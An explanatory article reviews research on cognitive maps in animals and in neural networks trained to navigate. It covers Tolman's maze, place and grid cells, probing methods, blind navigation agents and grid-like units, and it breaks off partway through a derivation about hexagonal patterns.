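# Cognitive maps in neural networks trained to navigate, and whether language models have them

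## What a cognitive map is and how researchers test for one

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places relate to one another that can be used to find new routes, such as shortcuts and detours. The American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats learn such maps of their mazes, and neuroscientists later found cells in the rat brain that track where the animal is. More recently, researchers have asked whether artificial neural networks learn them too. Some networks trained only to reach a goal, or only to keep track of their own position, develop internal states from which an observer can draw a plan of the surroundings. The question is harder to settle for large language models, which learn from text rather than by moving around, but can answer many questions about where things are. Researchers disagree about whether these models have anything like a map, partly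 over the facts and partly because they use the word "map" for different things and accept different kinds of evidence for one.

### From Tolman's maze to place cells and grid cells

Tolman was arguing against the behaviourist view that an animal in a maze learns a chain of responses: go left at this corner, go right at the next. His best-known evidence comes from a 1946 experiment, which *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes in detail. Tolman and two colleagues taught 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a long runway with several right-angled turns to food. Then they blocked the runway near its start and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform. One of these led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats counted, 19 ran to the end of that path, and nine took the next most popular path. A rat that had learned only a chain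 of turns would have no reason to favour the direct path, so Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food was. Psychologists and philosophers usually read his 1948 article as a turn away from behaviourism towards inner representations, though *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore) argues that this interpretation reads later psychological ideas into the text.

Tolman never specified what such a map would consist of, but John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel did in a 1978 book on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. In their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) describe a map as a set of place representations, linked by the distances and directions between them, which an animal builds as it explores. They contrast this with route strategies, where the animal heads for a landmark or makes a fixed movement at a cue. Route strategies grow stronger with repetition,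 whereas an animal can add something to its map after a single visit. The map also lets the animal head for places it cannot currently perceive.

The map is also allocentric, meaning that it describes places relative to the surroundings. O'Keefe and Nadel illustrate this with a red and a blue ball on a billiard table. If you walk to the other side of the table, the ball that was on your left is now on your right. The balls' positions have changed in egocentric terms, relative to the observer, but neither ball has moved relative to the table or the room. O'Keefe and Nadel thought the brain must have this fixed framework from the start and only fill it in from experience. A neural network usually starts from random numbers, so if one develops a map without its designers supplying the framework, the map is some evidence of how much of the framework can be learned.

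The biological evidence came from recordings of single neurons. In 1971 O'Keefe found place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in one particular location. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser reported grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The three shared the Nobel Prize for these discoveries (Nobel Assembly, 2014). A grid cell fires at many locations, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. One grid cell can't identify which of these locations the animal is in, because it fires identically at all of them. But grid cells come in a handful of groups, or modules, with different patterns, and the combination of active cells across modules can identify the animal's position.

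### A list of routes, a graph or a metric map

Suppose a walker knows two paths, one running 300 metres east from A to B and the other running 400 metres north from B to C. The walker is at A and wants to get to C.

A list of routes gives the walker a series of places with an action attached to each ("at the fountain, turn left"). If the list has only routes from A to B and from B to C, it doesn't cover the trip from A to C. A graph records which places connect to which, so the walker can use it to plan the 700-metre trip from A through B to C, even without having made the whole trip before. If the path beyond B is closed and the graph contains another way round through D, the walker can find that detour too. But the graph doesn't give the direction or straight-line distance from A to C across the open field between them. For that the walker needs a metric map, which records distances and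 directions. On this map, C is 300 metres east and 400 metres north of A, so it is 500 metres away in a straight line, about 53 degrees north of east. Cutting across the field is 200 metres shorter than going through B.

*From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) makes these distinctions and adds an intermediate form, the labelled graph, in which each link has a rough length and each junction a rough angle. A walker can estimate a shortcut from these labels, but they may be inconsistent, so adding up the links around a closed loop may not lead back to the starting point. A metric map prevents this inconsistency by giving every place one position in a common coordinate system.

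People seem to rely mostly on the intermediate form. Chrastil and Warren let 32 volunteers walk around a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes, then asked them to take the shortest route from one object to another. On 40% of trials, a barrier blocked the usual path. The volunteers reached the target on 53% of the direct trials and 60% of the detour trials, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight objects. Of the successful trips, 63% of the direct ones and 90% of the detours followed routes the person had not walked while exploring, which rules out a list of memorized routes. The volunteers also tended to take the shorter of two routes with equally many junctions, and a graph without lengths would not explain this preference. But in an earlier study with the same maze, when people had to walk in a straight line to an unseen object, half of them were near chance and the average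 error was around 70 degrees.

Requiring a cognitive map to be an accurate metric map seems too strict, because most of those volunteers would then not have one. The definition at the start covers both graphs and metric maps but excludes lists of routes. *Metric information in cognitive maps* makes the same distinction, counting a navigator as having a map if it can infer new routes from segments it already knows. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents without sight to cross unfamiliar houses. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, they define "map" differently, as any spatial representation that supports behaviour like shortcuts. They acknowledge that O'Keefe and Nadel also require the navigator to reach its goal from any starting point without being told where that point is, and tie the concept to a specific mechanism in the hippocampus.

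As *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* notes, the labels on a graph may become so accurate with experience that a task such as pointing at an unseen object can't distinguish the graph from a metric map.

### Path integration

The lengths and directions on a metric map have to come from somewhere, and one likely source is the navigator's own movement. Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, write the requirement as

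g(x + Δx) = f(g(x), Δx)

Here x is the true position, g(x) is the internal state that stands for it, and Δx is the movement just made. The rule f receives the old internal state and the movement, but not x itself, and must produce the internal state for the new position. The walker who goes 300 metres east and then 400 metres north can satisfy the equation by keeping running totals of the distance east and the distance north, and then head straight back to A by reversing both.

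Path integration is demanding because one rule has to work everywhere. A step north must change the internal state correctly whether the animal is by the door or in the far corner. Grid cells suit this well because the cells in a module share the same pattern, each shifted by a different amount. The currently active cell and the step taken therefore determine which cell in the module should fire next, wherever the animal is. Dorrell and Whittington also cite more direct evidence from an experiment that removed a type of receptor from the region. This disrupted grid cells but left other spatially selective cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

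To have a map, the walker must store places along with the positions where it met them. Path integration alone doesn't do this. The two running totals give the way back to A, but they don't record where B was or that B existed.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

An artificial neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training gradually changes the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, so that the outputs score better. Researchers look for a map in the network's hidden state, which is the list of numbers it holds at a given moment or layer partway through the calculation.

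A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it combines its previous hidden state with the new input to produce the next hidden state, which is its only memory of what came before. The path integration equation has the same form, with g(x) as the hidden state and Δx as the input. A recurrent network that receives its own movements as input could therefore learn to path-integrate, but the form does not guarantee that it will. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues use a common type of recurrent network called a long short-term memory (LSTM), in which learned gates control what the network keeps and discards.

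Those agents learned by reinforcement learning. The network chooses an action, the simulator returns a reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Nobody shows the network a correct route. For a navigating agent, the reward might be a small amount for each step that brings it closer to the goal and a bonus for stopping there.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which handle sequences differently. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) explains that the model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and associates a vector, or list of numbers, with each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one token retrieve information from earlier tokens. The basic training task is to predict the next token from the text so far.

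A recurrent network must compress everything it will need into one hidden state, while a transformer can still access the vectors for all the earlier text. This difference matters for cognitive maps because a transformer reading a description of a walk could update a position at every step, or it could combine the steps only when a question requires it. Good answers alone don't show which it did.

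### Reading a map out with a probe

The most common test uses a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity such as position from another network's hidden states. They record hidden states at many known locations, fit the probe on some of these states and check its predictions on the rest. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they predict each coordinate as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

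Studies often report the result as R², which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average. Even a high R² can leave large errors. If the north–south positions of a set of cities have a standard deviation of 1,000 kilometres, an R² of 0.91 leaves 9% of the variance unexplained. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, so the typical error is 300 kilometres. A probe this accurate can place a city in roughly the right region, but its estimates are far too coarse for planning a drive.

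A good probe score also needs a baseline, because even a network with random weights contains a scrambled version of its input, which a probe can often unscramble. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis falsely detected brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where a simple probe on the hidden states could tell positive from negative film reviews better than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing. Researchers can account for this by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and comparing the scores. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models through their training, recommends the same comparison. Wijmans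 and colleagues did this with their blind agents. The floor plan that a decoder drew from the agents' memory overlapped with the true one by 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones.

Even a wide gap shows only that the probe can detect information the network encodes, not that the network uses it. Similarly, a geologist might be able to tell where a hiker has been from the mud on their boots, even though the hiker doesn't use the mud to navigate.

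Probes can also miss information that a network contains. Dorrell and Whittington note that no linear decoder can recover position from a code that spreads it over combinations of cells, as several modules of grid cells do. If a linear probe finds nothing in a network, it may have been too simple for the code.

### Testing behaviour

In behavioural tests, researchers check whether the navigator can do what a map would allow. For example, it might have to take a shortcut across ground it has never covered, find its way after the experimenter forces it off its chosen route (a detour test), or navigate a place it was not trained in. A common score for navigating agents is SPL, success weighted by path length. A failed trip scores 0, and a successful trip scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so reaching the goal by a path twice as long as necessary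 scores 0.5.

Tolman's experiment is the classic test of this kind, but most later experiments have not reproduced its result. Duvelle and Grieves gathered 13 published studies that used the sunburst maze, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and humans. Only 17% of the experiments showed shortcutting above chance. In 32% the subjects preferred a path right next to the blocked one, and in 26% they showed no preference. The original result could also have a simpler explanation. The only light in Tolman's room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have run towards the lamp without knowing where anything was. However, Duvelle and Grieves find that neither the lamp nor any other single quirk of the experiment explains why its result differed from the later ones. One follow-up included something like an untrained control. Rats that had never run the training route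 also tended to choose the paths beside it, which suggests that the shape of the apparatus partly caused that preference.

Failure is also hard to interpret. An animal that has a map may be too anxious or too curious in a new apparatus to head for food, or it may reasonably try to rejoin the route it knows beyond the obstruction. Results from networks are ambiguous in similar ways. If a network succeeds in an unfamiliar building, it can't have memorised the route, but it may be relying on general habits such as following walls. A network that fails a detour test might have a decent map but plan poorly with it.

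### Changing the hidden state

In a causal intervention, researchers change a hidden state to see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. For example, a probe might read "at B" from a hidden state, which researchers then alter so that the probe reads "at C". If the network uses this information, it should start giving directions from C. If it still gives directions from B, the probe was probably reading information that the network doesn't use to navigate.

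Qin and colleagues use a version of this that combines hidden states from different prompts. One prompt states that Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol. Another has the same structure with Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers replace the hidden states at the first mention of "Beth" with those recorded at "Eve", then ask the model who Eve's mother is. If the model had stored the relationship as a tag on Eve, the transplanted states would include that tag and the answer should be Daisy. If it had stored an abstract family tree and attached names to positions in it, Eve should now occupy Beth's position and the answer should be Alice. The model's answers fit Alice. The experiment is persuasive because the two accounts predicted different answers in advance.

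This is the strongest available test, but it can produce false positives and false negatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects several. Disabling a component that the network uses may have no effect because another component compensates. Altering the network's internal state can activate a pathway that it would not normally use. Some causal methods have produced tidy explanations of networks with random weights, so the untrained control is worth running here too.

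### Three meanings of "transfer to language models"

People who ask whether findings about navigating networks transfer to language models may be asking whether networks that learn from text also form maps. Researchers can answer that with probes, behavioural tests and interventions on the language model itself. Work by Qin and colleagues addresses this question, although their tasks concern relationships such as kinship and age order rather than physical space.

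The question can also be whether a language model can reuse what is learned from navigation. Researchers might train a language model on mazes and test whether it then gives better directions in a city, or build weights from a navigating network into a language model. Either way, they need to compare the result with a similar model that had the same amount of some other training. Finding a map inside an ordinary language model wouldn't be evidence of such reuse, since the model could have learned the map from text alone.

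A third version of the question is whether a transformer stores and retrieves information in a way that resembles how the hippocampus and neighbouring brain regions do. Because this compares architectures, even a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about any place, could show the resemblance.

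## The view that learning to navigate produces a map

Some researchers think that having to navigate is enough to give a network a map. They argue that the best way to reach goals in places the network has never seen is to store the layout while moving through it, so the network develops a map even though no one designed it or asked for it. The strongest evidence comes from the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, because an agent that can't see has few other ways to navigate well.

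### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

The agents move through simulated copies of real houses. On each trip, an agent starts at a random spot and receives the goal as coordinates relative to that spot, for example 5 metres north and 2 metres west. It can step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees to either side, or stop. The trip succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. At every step the agent receives its own position and heading relative to the start. It has no camera or sense of touch, so it can detect a wall only when a step forward doesn't change its position as expected.

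The agent's memory is an LSTM with a hidden state of 3,072 numbers, and nothing in the network's design is specific to space. The reward for each step is the number of metres by which the agent got closer to the goal, minus 0.001, and a successful stop earns 2.5. The simulator measures closeness along the shortest walkable route, not in a straight line, so the reward carries some information about the layout during training. The agent receives no reward during testing. The agents trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings, and the researchers tested them on 1,008 trips in 18 others. The memory starts empty on every trip, so any information it holds about a test building must come from that trip.

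The agents reached the goal on 95.1% of trips, with an average SPL of 62.9 on a scale where 100 means always taking the shortest route. For example, an agent that walks 16 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 10/16 of 100, or 62.5. Failed trips score 0, and without them the average would be about 66, so a typical successful route was roughly one and a half times as long as necessary.

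The agents spent most of their time close to walls, so Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a classic wall-following method, the Bug algorithm. It heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it gets past. Its main difficulty is choosing between left and right, and the researchers gave their version the correct choice every time. It reached every goal but had an SPL of only 46.0. The trained agents were clearly doing something better than plain wall-following, but they might not need a map for that, only a good sense of when to leave a wall.

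The variety of houses mattered a lot. When the researchers trained agents in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from trip to trip, the agents memorised the shortest routes. They reached an SPL of 99 in that house and failed on every trip in a new one. If learning to navigate does produce a skill for mapping new places, it seems to do so only when the agent can't succeed by memorising one place.

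### How much the agents remember

An agent that could use only its current observation almost never reached the goal. Performance improved as Wijmans and colleagues let the memory cover more steps, and levelled off only at around 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel on average. Cutting off the memory puts an agent in a situation it never trained for, so this method may exaggerate how much history it needs. Agents trained with short memories from the start did better than agents whose memories were cut off after training. But even with a memory of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

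A linear probe on the hidden state also predicted whether the agent's last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that used only ten of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers was 96% accurate. Since the agents have no collision sensor, they must have learned to compare the movement they attempted with their actual movement. Detecting collisions is far from having a map, but a blind agent would need to do it to build one, because collisions are its only direct evidence of where the walls are.

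### Transplanting a memory

The central experiment is based on work that Emil Menzel published in 1973. A person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

In the version with networks, an agent first travels from a start S to a target T in an unfamiliar house. The researchers then copy its final hidden state into a second blind agent with the same architecture, the probe agent, which must also travel from S to T. The probe agent is trained to use such hidden states, but that training doesn't change the first agent, so the first agent never learns to store anything for the probe agent's benefit.

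The probe agents reached an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the agents whose memories they received. The best agents with cameras score about the same, around 84. One control group of probe agents started with an empty memory, and another received the memory of a network with random weights that the researchers had moved along the trained agent's route. Both groups scored about 72, 13 points lower than the probe agents with real memories. The random network's memory was no better than an empty one, so an LSTM has to learn to store useful information about a house.

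The 13-point difference is a fairer measure of what the memory contributes than the 22-point difference between the probe agents and the original agents. Part of the larger difference arises because the probe agents attempted only trips that the original agents had completed, whereas the original agents' average includes their failures.

The memory worked equally well for the return trip from T to S, which a stored sequence of turns would not explain. The probe agents also took shorter routes, partly by skipping many of the first agent's excursions, the stretches where its path looped back on itself. Of 216 trips that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% had at least one excursion, and the average excursion was about 8 metres long. Probe agents with real memories cut out far more of this wasted distance than the controls did.

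They also crossed ground that the first agent had never covered. On trips where the first agent had done worse than average, the probe agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory includes inferences about unexplored space, for example that an agent that has gone along two sides of a room can walk diagonally across it. That may be right, but a single step is 0.25 metres, so these averages fit cutting corners better than taking new routes through other rooms.

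A simpler kind of memory could explain much of this. The hidden state might hold only a trail of positions the agent passed through, with the loops deleted. The probe agent receives its own position at every step, so it could follow the trail in either direction and smooth out the bends. Such a trail would allow small shortcuts, but it is closer to a list of routes than to a graph of the house. Researchers could tell the two apart by sending the probe agent to a third place, such as a room that the first agent visited on an excursion. They could also block the trail and see whether the probe agent finds a way round faster than one with an empty memory. Either experiment would come closer to testing O'Keefe and Nadel's requirement that a map should work from any starting point.

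### Drawing a floor plan from the memory

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from an agent's final hidden state. For each spot within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, the decoder predicts whether it is walkable. The score is the area that both the drawn plan and the true plan mark as walkable, divided by the area that at least one of them marks as walkable. The trained agents scored 32.5% and the untrained agents 12.5%. The measure is strict. If the two plans have the same amount of walkable space, a score of 32.5% means that about half of the drawn walkable space is in the right place, and 12.5% means that just over a fifth is.

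It is unclear how much of this plan comes from the agent and how much from the decoder. When an agent has walked along one wall, the decoder often draws a second wall parallel to it, as if the agent were in a corridor, even though the agent may never have touched the second wall. The decoder was trained on many houses and can fill in what is usually there, and Wijmans and colleagues agree that it needs this knowledge to draw unvisited areas.

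The comparison with untrained agents partly answers this objection, because their decoder had the same chance to learn what houses look like and still did much worse. But perhaps a trained agent's memory just holds a clearer record of the route, and the decoder guesses the house from that. A stricter control would give the decoder only the route, as a list of positions and collisions, without the agent's memory. If its plans of the house were just as good, there would be little reason to think the agent had worked out the layout.

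The memory is also selective. Another decoder, which estimates where the agent was earlier in the trip, is off by 1.0 metre on average for positions 100 steps back. With a hidden state from an unrelated trip, the error is 3.2 metres. But the decoder makes systematic errors about excursions, which suggests that the agent discards them. This is sensible for an agent with one goal, which has no further use for a dead end once it has left, but it would be a serious problem for an agent that later needed something from there. O'Keefe and Nadel's map fills in as an animal explores, regardless of its current goal, whereas the blind agents' map (if it is one) depends on the goal. Researchers have also asked whether transformers keep more when they train by exploring.

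### The position sensor

Unlike networks trained directly to track position, the blind agents receive their exact position at every step. They therefore do not need to work out an internal state for their new position from the old state and the latest movement, as in the path integration equation. Their sensor and movements are also free of noise, whereas an animal that adds up its own steps accumulates errors. The main experiments can therefore show only that a network learns where the walls and openings are when it always has its coordinates.

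In a further experiment, the researchers switched off the position sensor of probe agents that had received a trained agent's memory, leaving them with only that memory and their own previous action. These agents often completed trips of up to about 5 metres, so they must have kept rough track of their position over that distance, even when they bumped into things. But their training included an extra reward for turning in the right direction, because they had trouble learning to turn around without it.

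### Why sight might prevent a map

If navigation naturally produces maps, agents that can see should have them too. Wijmans and colleagues examined an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. The transplant experiment was not useful here because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest route, leaving a probe agent little room to improve. The researchers therefore trained a decoder to draw floor plans, as before, with mixed results. The trained agent scored 40.1% on overlap with the true plan, while an untrained one scored 42.9%. The trained agent did better on balanced accuracy, scoring 61.8% to the untrained agent's 53.1%. This measure gives equal weight to walkable and blocked spots, so guessing scores 50%.

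The untrained agent's two scores show a weakness in the overlap measure. In an open house, a decoder that marks nearly everything as walkable gets a decent overlap score even if it barely distinguishes floor from wall. Balanced accuracy is probably the better guide, and it gives limited support to a map in the sighted agent. For the same reason, the blind agents' 32.5% is harder to interpret without a balanced accuracy score.

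Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that a map emerges only when the task has no easy solution. A sighted agent has an easy solution, since it can look for openings and steer around obstacles as it meets them. They add that a sighted agent might store something sparser than a floor plan, such as a graph of connected places, and rely on its camera for the details. A decoder that draws floor plans could easily miss this sparser representation.

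Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with a Mole*, explain why training might favour the easy solution. Suppose a sighted agent is about to walk into an obstacle and the training signal corrects it. The agent could learn to avoid obstacles it currently sees, or to avoid obstacles it has stored in an internal map. The first option requires no memory beyond the current step. For the second, the correction has to travel back through many steps of the calculation to the moment when the agent saw the obstacle, and it tends to fade on the way. Training will therefore tend to find the first option. Their argument is about networks that imitate shortest routes, but fading signals are also a problem for recurrent networks that learn from reward.

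Their remedy is to make the easy solution impossible. A sighted agent moves through a building, and at regular waypoints it passes its hidden state to a blind helper agent. The helper has to reach several nearby points using only that hidden state, and its mistakes are used to train the sighted agent's memory. The researchers discard points that the helper could reach by walking nearly straight, since these wouldn't improve the memory. With this training, a physical robot navigated a real office building significantly better. A sighted network can evidently store a usable layout when it is trained on a task that requires one. But here that task was the helper's, so the result also fits the idea that ordinary navigation training doesn't lead a sighted network to store a layout.

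Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, varied how much visual information agents received while searching for an invisible reward in a single maze with fixed walls. An LSTM agent with full visual input succeeded on 93% of trips, but its hidden units did not respond to particular places as place cells do. The researchers suggest it relied on something like visual search. When they cut the input to 16 features, each active about 2.5% of the time, the LSTM agent's success rate fell to 56%. An agent with a fixed memory modelled on the hippocampus reached 86% with the same sparse input, and many of its units became tuned to particular places.

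These units mattered for behaviour. Scrambling the outgoing connections of the 32 units that carried the most information about location lengthened the average trip from 1,065 to 2,794 frames, while scrambling those of the 32 units that carried the least had no effect. The conjecture about easy solutions predicts this pattern, but the place-tuned agent differed from the LSTM agent in its memory as well as its input, and its designers had built that memory in.

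A cleaner test would train LSTM agents in the same houses, with the same reward, and vary only how useful their vision is. Researchers could shorten the camera's range, narrow its view or black it out at random moments. If Wijmans and colleagues are right, the gap in balanced accuracy between trained and untrained agents should grow as vision gets worse. Researchers could also test whether an agent uses its map by switching off the camera halfway through a trip. If it does, it should cope better in parts of the house it has already seen. They could also try to decode which rooms connect, in case sighted agents store a graph.

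Other studies have found spatial information in sighted agents, but it falls short of a map. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) showed that it was possible to read out which nearby locations an agent could reach and how far it was from its starting point. Masking certain single neurons changed the agents' behaviour dramatically. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied 262 trips by a physical robot and found that its memory contained parts of the scene's structure, the explored area and short-range plans. The robot's training included direct supervision about the goal's position, so reward alone did not produce these contents.

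Some of the 2026 work on sighted agents guides the learning of a map or builds in spatial structure, rather than relying on a map to emerge. *LASAR* (2026) cites benchmarks on which powerful models handle nearby space well but struggle with relationships over longer distances, and argues that training should guide the construction of internal maps. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) gives a legged robot a memory organised by location from the start. These choices suggest that engineers don't expect ordinary training to produce good enough maps. They don't refute the view that navigation produces maps, because engineers may have good practical reasons to build in what a network could eventually learn.

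### Agents that see only their immediate surroundings

Two studies from 2025 use agents with partial sight. These agents see a small patch of the world around them and, unlike Wijmans and colleagues' agents, don't receive their position as an input.

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent network on random mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where it could see only the 3 by 3 squares around it. They repeatedly made slightly altered copies of the network, tested the copies on new mazes and shifted the network's weights towards those of the copies that ended up with the shortest routes. Each time a network reached the goal, it returned to the start with its hidden state intact, so it could improve on its first route. In 10,000 unseen mazes, the trained network reached the goal 96% of the time, and its final routes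 were close to the shortest possible.

To find out what the hidden state contained, Jin and Jia turned each route into a small blurred image. They then compared the hidden states with these images using canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of numbers in two datasets that rise and fall together. The ten strongest combinations each had a correlation above 0.8, while the correlations for random networks were mostly around 0.1 to 0.2.

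The causal test is more informative. Without intervention, agents took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When Jin and Jia inserted the hidden-state values associated with the best route, agents took only about 50. This held even when they randomised the rest of the hidden state, while randomising the inserted part instead returned the figure to about 250. The agents clearly use this information. But the images show the route and not the maze, so an agent given the best route's hidden state may only be receiving the route. Jin and Jia also collected many of their hidden states while agents repeated the same loop. A memorised list of moves could produce all of these results, so the experiment needs a detour test. If the agent has a map, then after a square on the inserted route is closed, it should still find a good route faster than an agent learning the maze from scratch.

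The task in the other study relies more on the agent's memory. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) placed agents in arenas of 96 by 96 squares with food, water and predators, and let them see 9 by 11 squares at a time. The reward depended on keeping health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum. The trained agents first explored in widening loops, then returned to patches of food by direct routes. A linear decoder could use an agent's hidden states to estimate its position relative to its starting point, both 50 to 100 steps earlier and 50 to 100 steps later. An egocentric version of the decoder did no better than chance.

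This is weaker support for the view that maps emerge than it looks, because the agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to the start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the agents' planning-like behaviour as emergent, but when they removed the prediction task, the decoder's performance dropped to chance. The position code might have survived in a form that a linear decoder can't read. That seems unlikely, because the agents also did worse in large arenas without the task, as they would if they had lost track of where they were. In small arenas they did just as well, and the way they moved around changed little.

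Reward alone was therefore enough to produce fairly sophisticated foraging but not a readable sense of position. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues didn't have to work out their position, because a sensor supplied it. Perhaps agents that are given their coordinates readily learn where the walls are by navigating, but need help to learn the coordinates themselves. The two tasks differ in other ways, though. An agent that only has to survive can stay near food and water, whereas one that must reach distant coordinates has to make long trips. A more direct test would be to retrain the blind agents without their position sensor, while still rewarding them for reaching the goal.

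### Is mapping a natural solution?

Wijmans and colleagues draw a broader conclusion by analogy with convergent evolution. Vertebrates and jellyfish evolved eyes independently, which biologists take as a sign that eyes are a natural response to a shared problem. An LSTM and a rat have even less in common than a vertebrate and a jellyfish, so if both form maps when they learn to navigate, mapping may be a natural solution to navigation for any agent that moves around.

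The analogy best supports the general point that spatial memory can arise in a system with no inborn framework for space, contrary to O'Keefe and Nadel's view that such a framework must be there from the start. It gives weaker support to the claim that brains and networks have arrived at the same thing, because eyes in different lineages share visible parts such as lenses, while the resemblance between brains and networks is in their abilities. Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about how the network stores its map or whether their agents have anything like grid cells.

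Another difficulty is that the evidence for cognitive maps comes largely from animals that can see, such as rats and people. If vision gives networks an easy way to avoid building a map, there must be a reason animals don't do the same. One possibility is that animals live in the same place for months or years and return to it for food, shelter and mates, so a layout they learn for one purpose is useful for many others. The agents of Wijmans and colleagues have one goal per trip and lose their memory when it ends. A sighted agent that kept its memory and had to reach many different goals in the same house would have much more reason to learn where everything is.

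## The view that the maps in trained networks owe much to the designers' choices

Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode their foraging agents' position from the network's activity only when training included predicting that position. A sceptic would expect more cases like this, because researchers choose a network's inputs, training targets and memory, often with a hoped-for result in mind. A map that seems to emerge from learning to navigate may therefore come partly from these choices.

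The sceptics' best evidence concerns grid cells. From 2018, several groups reported that networks trained to path-integrate develop units that fire in a regular lattice, much as grid cells do in a rat. The lattice "emerges" in the sense that nobody wrote it into the network's weights by hand. The dispute is over the stronger claim that learning to path-integrate leads most networks to develop one, which researchers can test by training many networks and counting how many do.

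### The first grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to track a simulated animal in an arena. At each step the network received the animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Training penalised errors in the coordinates, large input and output weights, and high activity. The activity penalty represented the energy that neurons use to fire. Nothing in the input repeated at regular intervals, yet some units became active at regularly spaced locations. Others were active in parallel bands or along one wall, and most of the rest had stable but irregular patterns.

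The lattices only partly resembled those of a rat's grid cells. They tended to be rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas a rat's grid cells often keep their hexagonal pattern in a square box. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have probably been in enclosures of other shapes, and suggested testing whether rats raised in a single square enclosure develop square grids. The order of development was a better match. Wall units appeared early in training and lattices later, much as border cells in young rats are present about two weeks after birth and grid cells mature at about four weeks.

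In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind published *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They trained an LSTM to path-integrate, but had it output its position as the activity of simulated place cells instead of as coordinates. Grid-like units appeared in a layer between the LSTM and the output. They then built this network into an agent that learned to find goals in mazes, and reported that the agent took shortcuts as mammals do. They concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

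Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, cast doubt on whether those units are grid cells. The usual measure is the grid score, which is high when a unit's firing pattern matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees. The units from Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher than random noise smoothed to remove fine detail. When the researchers removed a wall and the simulated animal walked past where it had been, most of the units stayed at the values they had reached at the boundary. These results are problems for the claim about grid cells, but they matter less for the shortcuts, which would be evidence of a map whether or not the units behind them had hexagonal firing patterns.

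### How a training target can favour hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues also had an explanation for why some networks develop square lattices, others irregular patterns and others hexagons. They had first set it out in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), and it starts from the output. Their networks, too, report position through simulated place cells spread over the arena, each with a bump of activity around its own location. The internal units have to combine, through a single layer of weights, to produce all these bumps. For one internal unit with firing pattern g, the best pattern is the one that minimises

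‖P − g gᵀP‖² + σ(g), subject to gᵀg = 1

Here P contains the target activity of every place cell at every location. The first term measures how much of P the unit fails to reproduce, and σ(g) penalizes firing below zero.

A pattern over a floor can be broken down into waves, which are stripes with different spacings and directions. If the place cells cover the arena evenly, the first term is smallest when g is made of the waves that are strongest in the place cells' patterns. The shape of the bump determines which waves are strongest. In a bell-shaped bump, or Gaussian, the strongest wave is infinitely long, which means it is uniform activity.

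So Sorscher and colleagues used a bump with a surround, meaning a ring where activity dips below its resting level. A simple way to make one is to subtract a wide Gaussian from a narrow one. Suppose that the narrow Gaussian has a width of 1 and the wide one a width of 2, and that they cancel out overall. The strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is then proportional to

e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

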